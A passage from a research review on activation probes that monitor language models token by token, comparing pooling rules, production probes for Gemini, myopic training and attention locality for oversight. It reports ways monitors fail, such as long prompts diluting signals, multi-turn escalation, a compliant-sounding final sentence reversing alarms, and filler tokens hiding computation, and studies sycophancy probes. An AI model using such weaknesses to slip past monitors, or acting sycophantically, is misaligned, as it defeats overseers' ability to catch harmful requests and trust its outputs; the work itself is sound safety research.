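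Later work shows that the original text can still be recovered. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost always produce different activations. Someone with the activations from one layer can therefore recover the prompt one token at a time, by trying every possible token at each position and keeping the one that reproduces the activations. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, reconstructed text from GPT-2's last layer and recovered words with distinctive content almost perfectly. Most errors involved common function words, whose input vectors lie close together.

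These results matter for privacy, since stored activations can reveal what a user wrote. They are much weaker evidence that the information in an activation is mostly about its own token, because a tiny trace of the original token is enough to identify it, even if nearly everything else in the activation is about other words.

### A convenient place to look

Moving information away from its source can also help an overseer. If a model gathers the sentiment of a clause at its comma, a monitor can read it there instead of searching every word. Researchers already use the last token this way. According to *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026), probes commonly read that token because it has attended to everything before it. The main alternative is to average the activations over the whole response.

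A few attention heads can also move much of this information. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the transfer of the rhyme to five heads. Patching only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break switched the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% when they replaced the line break's whole activation at the best layer. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two heads that read the rhyme from the last word and the line break as the model wrote the next line. In four couplets, patching these two heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of changing the rhyme at the line break.

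The two heads read both positions, though, so a summary doesn't have to replace its source. If an overseer edits only the summary, the heads may still get the original information directly from the source.

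## Monitors that read a language model token by token

A company that runs a chatbot has to decide whether to let each conversation continue, and it can't know in advance which token will contain evidence of a problem. An activation monitor makes this decision from the model's activations. A small classifier, often a linear probe, scores each token, and a pooling rule combines the scores into one. If the combined score exceeds a threshold, the system can block the reply or pass the conversation to a slower, more careful check.

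Such monitors need little extra compute because they read activations the model has to compute anyway. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that its probes use about a millionth as much compute as a language model reading the same text.

PatchCore takes the maximum of its patch scores, while BagNet takes the average. The choice between maximum and average matters more for a language model, because its input can range from ten tokens to a million.

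### From token scores to one verdict

Suppose a text has n tokens and the probe gives token j the score s_j = w·x_j + b, where x_j is the token's activation. The three simplest rules are

$$\text{mean}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j,\qquad \text{maximum}=\max_j s_j,\qquad \text{last token}=s_n$$

Attention pooling learns which tokens to count. One vector, v, scores each token, and a second vector, q, sets its weight:

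$$\text{attention}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_j\,(v\cdot x_j),\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{e^{q\cdot x_j}}{\sum_{k}e^{q\cdot x_k}}$$

Rolling-window pooling averages the scores over every run of m neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average:

$$\text{rolling window}=\max_t\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t}s_j$$

In this invented example, each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the monitor raises an alarm when its overall score is above 0. The 20 tokens are consecutive but not at the end. The window is ten tokens long, and attention gives each of these 20 tokens ten times the weight of any other token.

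| Rule | Request in a 100-token prompt | Same request in a 20,000-token prompt | Harmless 20,000-token prompt with one stray 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | −0.994 | −1.00 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Last token | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Attention | 3.3 | −0.94 | −1.00 |
| Rolling window | 5 | 5 | −0.4 |

In the long prompt, the mean is (20 × 5 − 19,980)/20,000 = −0.994, so the harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones. Attention has the same weakness, because each harmful token would need about 200 times the weight of a harmless one to bring the result above zero. Equal weights are enough in the short prompt, so training on short prompts doesn't require a probe to learn such a large ratio.

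The maximum finds the request at any length, but every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token exceeds the threshold with probability f, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a monitor wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 tokens and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 0.1% for 100 tokens, 18% for 20,000 and 99.99% for 900,000. Neighbouring tokens tend to score alike, so real false alarms would cluster and affect fewer prompts. Averaging scores over a rolling window of ten tokens is a compromise, because one high-scoring token can't raise the average very far.

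### Gemini's long prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested these rules in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026). They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They used mostly short prompts, because adding long ones made training 22 times as expensive. They then tested the probes on long prompts in which the request came before, after or in the middle of large amounts of computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

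Besides the standard rules, they tried two designs of their own. MultiMax has several scoring vectors, called heads, and adds up each head's highest score:

$$\text{MultiMax}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_j\,(v_h\cdot y_j)$$

Here y_j is the token's activation after a small neural network transforms it. The other design takes attention-weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and returns the highest.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Short attacks missed |
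|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 0.0% | 44.0% | 8.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% |
| Rolling window with attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% |

The mean, attention and maximum probes all failed in the way the arithmetic predicts. An attention probe that was switched to a maximum after training caught every long attack but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. Using the maximum in training as well reduced this false positive rate to 7.8%, although a version with 20 heads flagged 82.1% of the harmless prompts.

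Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling window for further tests, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. An attention probe trained on long prompts did about as well, so the rolling window's main benefit is that training takes less compute. An automated search through about 2,500 designs also produced rules that take a maximum.

Attacks that develop over several turns were harder to detect. They start innocently and escalate, so the intent may not be clear from any single passage. The rolling-window probe missed 26.3% of them. A linear probe with a running average missed 5.4%, but it flagged 75.4% of harmless conversations about security.

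The probes worked best in a cascade with a language model, where the probe classifies the clear cases and sends Gemini 2.5 Flash the prompts that score between two thresholds. Sending on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone. A cheaper setting still beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Monitors of this kind are also not robust to determined adversaries.

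### Judging a text before it is finished

A monitor that reads a reply as the model writes it has to score each token before the rest is written, but its training labels usually describe whole exchanges. The reply in a harmful exchange can open with "Sure, here is", and a probe that learns to treat those words as harmful will raise many false alarms, because harmless replies can open the same way.

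*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) addresses this by averaging scores over a sliding window and giving the most weight in training to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. The other tokens in a harmful exchange can then keep low scores. In use, a running average replaces the window:

$$\hat{z}_t=\gamma z_t+(1-\gamma)\hat{z}_{t-1}$$

where z_t is the score of the current token and γ sets how quickly the average responds. With γ = 0.1 and an average of −1, one token that scores 5 raises the average only to −0.4, while ten in a row raise it to 2.9.

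Smoothing is useful because some probes behave like keyword detectors. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that misclassified discussions of game strategy as harmful in intent because of their vocabulary. The paper's method requires evidence from several tokens.

### Finding invented facts

Language models sometimes invent names, dates and citations, and the error often occupies only a few tokens. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains a probe to score every token, using labels that mark whole phrases as supported or unsupported. In "born in 2002", only the final token, "02", may be wrong. Labelling every token in the phrase as false would teach the probe that "born" and "in" are signs of invention, so the training also includes a loss on the highest-scoring token in each phrase. The phrase's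 final score is

$$p_s=\max_{i\in s}p_i$$

where p_i is the probability that the probe gives token i of phrase s. If the four tokens score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the phrase scores 0.9, whereas the average would be 0.325. The maximum is fairly safe here because a phrase has few tokens. But a long reply has many phrases, so the false-alarm problem returns for anyone who wants one verdict on the whole reply.

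*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) also focuses on names, dates and citations, because they have clear boundaries. A detector may need the whole sentence to judge a broader claim, so a live warning would come late. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates detectors by the precision and recall of the tokens they flag. This tests locality more strictly than scoring a single verdict on the whole reply, because flagging the wrong tokens counts as an error even when the reply contains a hallucination.

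In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) apply the maximum to whole replies. Their detector turns each token's activation into a set of features, takes the maximum of each feature over the reply, and applies a linear classifier to the result. The maximum values of different features can therefore come from different tokens. They prove that, in an idealised case where only k of n tokens carry the signal, averaging also weakens what the detector can learn from each example, because the squared size of the gradient shrinks by a factor of about (k/n)².

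The detector beat probes that read one fixed position, such as the last token, by more on LongFact, whose prompts ask for long factual answers, than on short questions. This supports combining evidence from many tokens, but it doesn't show that the maximum is better than the mean.

### Evidence spread through a conversation

Averaging works better when many tokens carry some of the evidence. McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a bad answer could do serious harm. In one training example, a user asks for help assessing the risk that a dam will fail. The researchers trained the probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations as it processed text written by GPT-4o, then tested them on six other datasets, most of them written by people.

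McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules for pooling information across tokens. Attention, mean and softmax pooling, which weights each token by its own score, did best. Using only the last token consistently did badly. They suggest that the label often depends on every token. The last token can attend to the whole conversation, but nothing in the model's training requires it to record how serious the conversation is. Taking the maximum or using a rolling window did almost as well as the best rules on one set of medical dialogues, where particular words may have determined the label.

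One word can dominate an attention probe's output even though the probe uses every token. The probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". In another example, "jammer" got a high score, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the request as low-stakes. A heatmap of an attention probe therefore has to show both scores and weights.

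At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend probes as a first filter, where a false alarm leads only to another check.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Bajwa and Poesio found the same ranking with a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. On real conversations, their best mean-pooled probe reached an AUROC of 0.774, compared with 0.687 for their best last-token probe. They first had to exclude formatting tokens, which made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and diluted the average.

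### When the last token does best

The ranking reversed when Bajwa and Poesio tested for sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false belief. In their data, a professor might say that Bishkek is in Germany and ask the model where it is. The sycophantic reply is "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany", and the honest one ends in "Kyrgyzstan". On a new topic, arithmetic, the best last-token probe scored 0.879, and the mean-pooled probes came last.

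Bajwa and Poesio attribute this to their data, in which the replies follow a template and differ mainly in the last word. Averaging mixes that word with many that carry no information about the answer. An attention probe can learn to give the last word more weight, and in one example theirs put 38% of its weight on it.

The result doesn't show that the last token records a comparison between the user's claim and the truth. In 29% of the training examples labelled honest, the user was right and the model properly agreed. A probe that detects only whether the reply repeats the claim would rank every sycophantic reply above the other 71% of honest replies and tie with the 29%, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. If the arithmetic set has the same mix, the actual score of 0.879 is barely higher. The 0.976 on familiar topics is too high for this shortcut alone to explain, but Bajwa and Poesio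 did not test for it.

In August 2026, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues published a larger test, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, of monitors that check a case against a written rule. For example, the rule might require a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the case might describe data kept for 400 days. The researchers subtracted the average activation for violations from the average for compliant cases and scored new texts along the resulting direction. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B, averaged over 20 areas of regulation.

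| Tokens used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last token | 0.952 |
| Mean over response tokens | 0.932 |
| Maximum | 0.885 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.853 |

No text was longer than 512 tokens, so these results are little evidence about prompts as long as Gemini's. Averaging over only the response made up most of the mean's shortfall, which suggests that the surrounding text had diluted the signal. The scores are also inflated, because picking the best of 17 layers raises even a random direction's score to 0.714.

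The probe that Sadhu and colleagues tested had learned to recognise cases that sound like violations. Its AUROC was 0.955 when they deleted the rule, and the same when they substituted a rule from another area. These results don't support the natural explanation for why the last token works best, which is that the model can judge a violation only after reading both the rule and the case.

The monitor also depended heavily on how the text ended. Its AUROC fell to 0.668 when the text ended with the rule instead of the case. Adding one compliant-sounding sentence at the end reversed 72.4% of the correct alarms, while a misleading sentence at the beginning changed almost nothing.

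The researchers tested for the relation itself by combining pairs of rules with pairs of cases so that neither the rule nor the case alone gave the answer. For example, one rule might require a company to keep records for at most 90 days and the other for at least 90 days, while the company keeps them for 30 days in one case and 400 in the other. The original directions scored 0.50 to 0.54, and the best probe retrained on this data scored 0.670. A language model scored 0.507 when it had to answer in one token and 0.849 when it could reason step by step, although the researchers ran the step-by-step condition on only 40 of the 200 sets.

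The best pooling rule seems to depend less on the property itself than on where the evidence for it appears in a particular kind of text. These results don't fit neatly with the idea that the maximum suits properties found in a short span and the last token suits properties that exist only once the model has read everything. Seriousness often depends on the whole conversation, yet the last token detects it poorly. The last token clearly did better in two cases, both with texts whose decisive words were near the end. For a relation such as the one between a rule and a case, the answer may not be present at any token until the model has worked it out in writing.

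### How much the pooling rule matters

For passages of moderate length, other choices can matter more than the pooling rule. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts, such as academic tone and toxicity, in three language models. Most passages had 300 to 500 tokens. The best rule averaged an AUROC of 0.780, and using only the last token averaged 0.764, a gap of 0.016. Changing the method of building the direction from the examples made a difference of about 0.15. Many concepts were either easy or nearly impossible for every rule, which shrank the average gap between rules. On six concepts of medium difficulty, the best rule led the last token by 0.042 to 0.113.

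How hard a concept is to detect may also affect which rule works best. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance content in company-related text. Using the last token worked best for environmental content, and taking the maximum across tokens worked best for the other two. One explanation in the paper is that environmental content is the easiest to detect, so a summary at the last token is good enough, while the harder concepts depend on a few strong signals elsewhere in the text.

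Some comparisons put one rule at a disadvantage. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted its direction only on last tokens and found that taking the maximum over tokens did worse than using the last token in every case. The result shows that such a direction works poorly on other tokens. The maximum might have done better with a direction fitted on all tokens.

A probe can also learn the pooling rule from data. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) tested this on ToxicChat, a collection of real prompts to chatbots. With Llama-3.2-3B, fixed pooling reached an F1 score of 73.5%, a simple learned weighting reached 80.5%, and a larger attention mechanism reached 84.5%. The gain doesn't come from choosing tokens alone, because the learned versions also chose how to weight the model's layers, and the largest had 35 million parameters compared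 with about 3,000 for fixed pooling. The Gemini results show that weights learned on short prompts can fail on long ones.

Many researchers choose a rule for each task. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reads the last token of the prompt to predict which answer a model will choose, but averages over the whole reply to judge whether it is safe.

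Token scores can also serve as a heatmap. With mean pooling, the monitor's overall score divides exactly among the tokens, as BagNet's does among image patches. With max pooling, it comes from a single token. But the highlighted token may be a comma where the model has stored a summary of a clause, rather than the word that caused the score.

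## Training language models so that each token works mainly for itself

In ordinary language models, the activation at a token often holds information that the model needs only later, such as a summary of a clause stored at the comma that follows it. This makes a token-by-token heatmap harder to interpret. Researchers have tried two changes that might help. One, called myopic training, doesn't reward computation at one token for improving predictions at later tokens. The other limits which earlier tokens the model can attend to from each token.

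### How later tokens shape earlier computation

During training, a language model predicts the next token at every position in a text. The loss at a position is high if the model gave the correct token a low probability. Training uses the gradient of the total loss to adjust each weight so that the loss falls. Because attention lets later positions use information computed at earlier ones, training on a bad prediction at the tenth token can change how the model processes the third.

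Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate these effects by treating each position i as if it had its own copy of the weights, θ_i. The gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta \ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

where ℓ_j is the loss at position j. Myopic training keeps the terms with j = i and removes those with j > i. The model still reads earlier activations as usual, but training treats them as fixed numbers. A token can therefore use whatever it finds in earlier columns, but its loss can't change what the model learns to put there.

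*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a blog post from 2023, gives an example of early preparation. When a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it starts retrieving the tower's location, although the next word is probably just "is". Wu and colleagues distinguish two possible reasons for such behaviour:

- Pre-caching: the model has learned to compute something at this token because it helps at later ones, even if it is irrelevant to the next word.
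- Breadcrumbs: the model computes something because it helps to predict the next word, and the result happens to be useful later too.

Myopic training rules out deliberate pre-caching but leaves breadcrumbs in place. Formally, weights θ̃ are myopic if

$$\tilde\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta)$$

Here all positions before i use θ̃, and position i uses θ. With the earlier computation held fixed, no other weights would make better predictions overall. If M is the set of all myopic weights, the myopia gap is

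$$\min_{\tilde\theta\in M}\ell(\tilde\theta)-\min_{\theta}\ell(\theta)$$

A small gap means that breadcrumbs are nearly enough for a model to do well at a task, while a large gap means that it needs pre-caching. Nobody can find the lowest possible losses exactly for a real network, so researchers estimate the gap by training one model each way and subtracting the losses.

### A task that requires preparation

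Wu and colleagues first built a task where pre-caching should matter a great deal. At each position, the model receives a random number x_n and the result of a coin toss z_n, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It has to output

$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)\,x_n$$

If the coin shows 0, the model only has to copy its current number. If it shows 1, the model has to add up the sines for the previous ten numbers.

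A two-layer transformer can do this by computing sin(10x) at every position in the first layer, then collecting ten stored values in the second. But the sine at a position never helps with the answer at that same position, so myopic training doesn't reward computing it there. A myopic model has to gather ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines in the second layer, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

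The table gives the loss divided by p because the hard case occurs only a fraction p of the time. A model that always answers zero scores 1.26.

| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The myopic models did little or no better than always answering zero. Ordinary training worked even at p = 0.01, where there is a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that none of the next ten positions will need a given sine.

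Linear probes confirmed that the ordinary model was pre-caching. After the first layer, they could recover the sine of a position's own number from the activations there, but not the sines for earlier positions. The first-layer activations thus described their own position, although the model had computed the sine for later positions to use. Making each token work for its own prediction is therefore a different goal from making each activation describe its own token, and the two goals conflict here. A myopic model has to compute the sines of ten distant numbers at once, while the ordinary model computes one sine at each position.

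### What it costs in ordinary text

Real text needed much less preparation, at least for a small model. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small from scratch on 4.6 million passages, each cut to 64 tokens. The table also gives perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 27 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 27 tokens.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
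|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 | 27 |
| Myopic | 3.40 | 30 |
| Myopic, reading from a frozen ordinary model | 3.26 | 26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 | 206 |

The estimated myopia gap is 0.12. Reading earlier tokens lowers the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one, so the myopic model keeps 94% of the benefit. The model in the third row had to optimise only its current prediction, because a separate ordinary model supplied the activations for earlier tokens. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. GPT-2 small therefore seems to give up very little accuracy on the next token to prepare for later ones.

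The models' relative performance changed over the course of a text, which the average doesn't show. On a sample from a book, the myopic model did better than the ordinary one at the first few tokens, where it could devote all its computation to the next word, but it soon fell behind as text accumulated. The experiment used 64-token passages, so it can't show how far the myopic model would fall behind in a document of 100,000 tokens.

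Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. They describe pre-caching as no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. But they started from models that had already had ordinary training, then trained them further in each way. The myopic versions may have inherited useful features that myopic training would never have produced, which would make the measured gap too small. They may also have needed more time to adjust, which would make it too large.

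The blog post reports the same trend in models trained myopically throughout. It compares four ordinary and four myopic transformers, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and training settings tuned separately for each design. The myopic models performed only slightly worse at the smallest size, but the gap widened as the models grew. The post gives no figures and warns against treating the runs as strong evidence. Still, two sets of experiments with different weaknesses show the same trend, which is bad for overseers because the leading models are far larger than any of these.

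Myopic training can also make a small model much worse. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny four-layer models on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, so perplexity more than doubled. Part of the difference from the GPT-2 result may come from the method. By their description, Rofin and colleagues block gradients after the model has computed the keys and values that other tokens use, whereas Wu and colleagues let gradients from those tokens update the weights that produce the keys and values.

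Rofin and colleagues also show that myopic training weakens abilities that depend on computing something at one token for use at a later one. In one task, the model is given ten random tokens and must then output whichever token most often followed "A" among them. A two-layer transformer can solve this by marking every token that comes after an "A", then counting the marked tokens. The marks don't help predict the random tokens, so myopic training doesn't reward making them. Accuracy on the first answer was 99% with ordinary training and 76% with myopic training. Induction heads, which let a model complete "Mrs" with "Dalloway", also depend on two attention layers working together.

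### Whether a myopic model is easier to oversee

Wu and colleagues suggest that "it may be easier to understand what a model is doing" if everything it computes at a token serves the immediate prediction. No published work seems to have tested this on an oversight task, such as detecting harmful requests or finding a hidden goal. The available evidence is indirect and mixed.

The most encouraging result concerns filler tokens. A language model can use meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, for extra computation that someone reading the text can't see. Wu and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to either five or ten digits. The ordinary model did better with the longer padding, and got 99% of products of two five-digit numbers right. The myopic model's accuracy on the same problems fell from 39% to 5% with the longer padding. It apparently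 couldn't use the zeros to work on the answer, and the extra length probably also made the relevant digits harder to find.

An overseer might well want to rule out that sort of hidden work, but the myopic model was much less accurate. In another multiplication test, which used a four-digit and an eight-digit number, it was right 26% of the time, compared with 99% for the ordinary model.

Myopic training also doesn't fully ensure that the computation at each token serves the next prediction, as Wu and colleagues hope. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so it may compute a feature that helps at some positions at others where it has no use. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. To test it, they gave models ten random tokens followed by tokens that repeated the most frequent one so far. Tracking the most frequent token doesn't help predict the first ten, since they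 are random. Yet during those ten tokens, probes could read the most frequent token more easily in myopic models that used one set of weights throughout than in myopic models with separate weights for the two halves. So an auditor who finds a feature at a token in a myopic model still can't conclude that the feature serves the next prediction.

Rofin and colleagues trained models on transcripts of Othello, a board game, to predict which moves were legal. Probes recovered the state of the board less well from the myopic model than from the ordinary one, but in the story models, probes for grammar worked about equally well after either kind of training. Myopic training might therefore leave an auditor with less to inspect when a model has to keep track of a situation.

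Myopic training would also leave some planning untouched. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) had Qwen-3 models continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a", the model must already represent the word "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Switching off its internal features for the planned word made "an" less likely. This kind of planning improves the prediction of the very next token, so myopic training would encourage it just as much.

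Next-token prediction is also only the first stage of training. A commenter on the blog post points out that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, also learned from whether its reasoning led to a good result. That signal rewards early tokens for their effect on later ones. Myopic pretraining would not stop a model from learning at this stage to prepare for later tokens, and it isn't obvious what a myopic version of the stage would look like.

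Overseers can measure preparation in an ordinary model without retraining it. Rofin and colleagues switch off one feature at position i and record how much the model's predictions change. If d_j is the change in the prediction of token j, their score is

$$Q=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1}d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

If switching off a feature changes the next prediction by 0.2 and the three after that by 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, then Q is 1, meaning the feature matters as much for later tokens in total as for the next one. Among 14,565 features in Gemma 2 2B, Q ranged from 0.002 to about 13,700. The highest score belonged to a feature for definitions of classes and methods in computer code, which often matter many tokens later.

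An overseer could use Q to find which features to interpret in light of later text. It doesn't identify plans, though. Features with high scores were, if anything, less useful than others for predicting the next few tokens.

### Penalising attention between blocks of text

Joachim Diederich has proposed language models that he calls localist, which learn to keep their attention within short blocks of text. The hope is that a person can then see which block the model relied on. One version adds a penalty to the usual loss:

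$$L=L_{\text{LM}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,d\big(\text{block}(i),\text{block}(j)\big)$$

A_ij is the attention from token i to token j, summed over heads and layers. The distance d is zero within a block and grows between blocks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Diederich (2025), in *AILA*, tested a related penalty on a two-layer model with 23 million parameters, using blocks of five tokens. The main measure of success was attention entropy:

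$$H_i=-\sum_j A_{ij}\log_2 A_{ij}$$

Attention spread evenly over k tokens has an entropy of log₂ k bits, so lower values mean more concentrated attention. The last column gives the k that corresponds to each entropy.

| Penalty strength | Perplexity | Entropy | Equivalent number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.66 | 7.18 bits | 145 |
| 0.4 | 4.67 | 7.17 bits | 144 |
| 0.6 | 4.65 | 7.14 bits | 141 |
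| 0.8 | 9.81 | 7.01 bits | 129 |
| 1.0 | 8.51 | 5.36 bits | 41 |

Diederich recommends a penalty strength of 0.6, at which the model performs as well as it does without a penalty. This is because the penalty barely changes the model at that strength. Attention still spreads over the equivalent of 141 tokens, compared with 145 without the penalty. Only the strongest penalty concentrated attention much, and it nearly doubled the perplexity.

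The results look doubtful. The model reportedly guessed the next word correctly about 84% of the time, which is implausibly high for any language model on encyclopedia text, let alone one this small. Diederich measured attention entropy on samples of 200 tokens. If each token could attend only to itself and earlier tokens in the sample, the average entropy could not exceed 6.23 bits. Most of the reported values are above 7, so the model may have been able to see the words it had to predict.

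In *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025), Diederich further trained the pretrained model GPT-2 small on a single book. The penalty increased with depth, from close to zero in the early layers to its strongest in the last. With fixed blocks of five tokens, perplexity rose from 7.57 to about 49.5, a 6.6-fold increase. With blocks that followed the meaning of the text, such as "detected suspicious activity", it rose only 4%, to 7.87.

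Diederich concludes that blocks must follow the structure of language. That is plausible, but boundaries alone seem unlikely to explain such a large difference. In the paper's example sentence, the four meaning-based blocks average just under five tokens, about as long as the fixed blocks. The figure for fixed blocks has no error bars and comes from early experiments, so other details of the training may have differed too.

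The version with no penalty in the first layer again changed little. Its attention entropy was 2.43 bits, compared with 2.42 for ordinary training. The share of attention that stayed within the blocks rose from 12% to 19%, whereas a uniform penalty in all layers raised that share to 51% but also raised perplexity by 22%. In the example sentence, the unpenalized first layer had a higher share than the last layer.

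Even a large fall in attention entropy would be weak evidence of better oversight. A token that attends only to one comma has zero entropy, but the comma may hold a summary of everything before it. This is a particular problem for a penalty concentrated in the late layers, because the early layers have already moved information between blocks.

Diederich's own reading of an attention map shows how easily such maps mislead. The example sentence describes a neural network that finds suspicious activity in a brain scan and triggers a safety alert. In the last layer of GPT-2, the final full stop gave 58% of its attention to the opening words, "The neural network", and 5% to "detected suspicious activity". Diederich takes this to mean that the model based its decision mainly on the subject of the sentence. But language models often give a large share of attention to the first token of a text,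 whatever that token is, and GPT-2 was only predicting what would follow a full stop. Diederich acknowledges that entropy and similar measures don't show whether the method helps people understand a model, and calls for studies with human experts.

### Windows that still let information through

Developers have tested limits on attention far more thoroughly for another purpose, saving memory. A model normally stores keys and values for every earlier token, so the memory it needs grows with the length of the text. A layer with a sliding window needs to store them only for the most recent tokens.

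Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes models with five windowed layers, each with a 1,024-token window, for every layer of full attention. In tests on small versions, the proportion of windowed layers had little effect on perplexity, even at seven to one, and much shorter windows didn't raise it noticeably. With 32,000 tokens of text, a model with full attention in every layer needed 60% more memory than its weights alone. Mixing the two kinds of layer, with 1,024-token windows, reduced that overhead to less than 15%.

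These models keep some layers of full attention, which limits what the tests show about locality. *Selective Attention Improves Transformer* (2024) compares 12-layer models with and without such layers. When every layer had a 32-token attention window, log perplexity was 2.786. Giving every fourth layer full attention lowered it to 2.705, reducing perplexity by about 8%. All the windowed designs still did worse than the model with full attention in every layer.

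Perplexity also underestimates how much performance drops on some tasks, because it averages over all tokens and most words are predictable from recent text. A model could lose the ability to find one clause on page 3 of a contract with hardly any change in its perplexity.

The more serious limitation for an overseer is that information can travel much further through stacked windows than through a single one. In a model with 30 layers, each with a window of 1,024 tokens, information from token 1 can travel 30 × 1,023 = 30,690 tokens.

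Average influence fades long before that limit, but DeLise and Cromelin's tests with planted codes showed that particular items can still reach later tokens after their own activations are gone.

If every layer confined attention to separate blocks of five tokens, information could never leave its block, however many layers the model had, and the first token of each block would have no context. Sliding windows avoid this because they overlap, but the overlap also lets information travel further with each layer, so an overseer can't assume that a token is influenced only by the tokens in its window.

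Attention windows may make the content of activations less local. With full attention, a late token can read a distant fact directly from its source. In the 30-layer example, the fact can reach token 30,691 only if 29 tokens in between carry it, including tokens whose text is unrelated to it. Training with windows therefore rewards a model for storing distant information in unrelated places. Myopic training would remove much of that incentive, since it wouldn't reward a token in the middle for carrying a fact that only later tokens need. A model with both restrictions would probably perform worse on long texts than a model with either one, though none of these experiments combined them.

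Gemma 3 shows that attention windows don't prevent summaries over short distances. Its 27-billion-parameter version was the only model in Ma and Rui's main test that relied on a rhyme stored at a line break. A couplet fits within the model's 1,024-token windows, so they didn't restrict this.

A less drastic option is to let tokens attend to distant text in less detail. *Dual Dimensionality for Local and Global Attention* (2026) tests a design in which each token attends to nearby tokens in full and to earlier ones through fewer dimensions. With 128 or 256 dimensions for distant tokens, models the size of Pythia-70M came close to the perplexity of ordinary attention, and with 64 there was a modest gap. Perplexity was consistently worse when the dimensions were reduced for nearby tokens too. Distant information might be easier to monitor when it passes through fewer dimensions, but the only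 benefit measured so far is that perplexity barely rises.

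## Keeping a function in a known part of the network

Attention windows and myopic training constrain what a model does at each token. Modularity is a different kind of locality, in which a function is in a known set of the network's neurons and weights rather than at known patches or tokens. Most experiments on training for locality have been about modularity.

If a network had labelled parts, someone worried about a language model's knowledge of viruses could inspect or delete the neurons that hold it. The Sokoban agent's path channels were such parts, but researchers had to find and label them by hand after training. The methods here try to create such parts during training by penalizing long connections, removing most connections, or controlling which data can change which weights.

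### Charging for long connections

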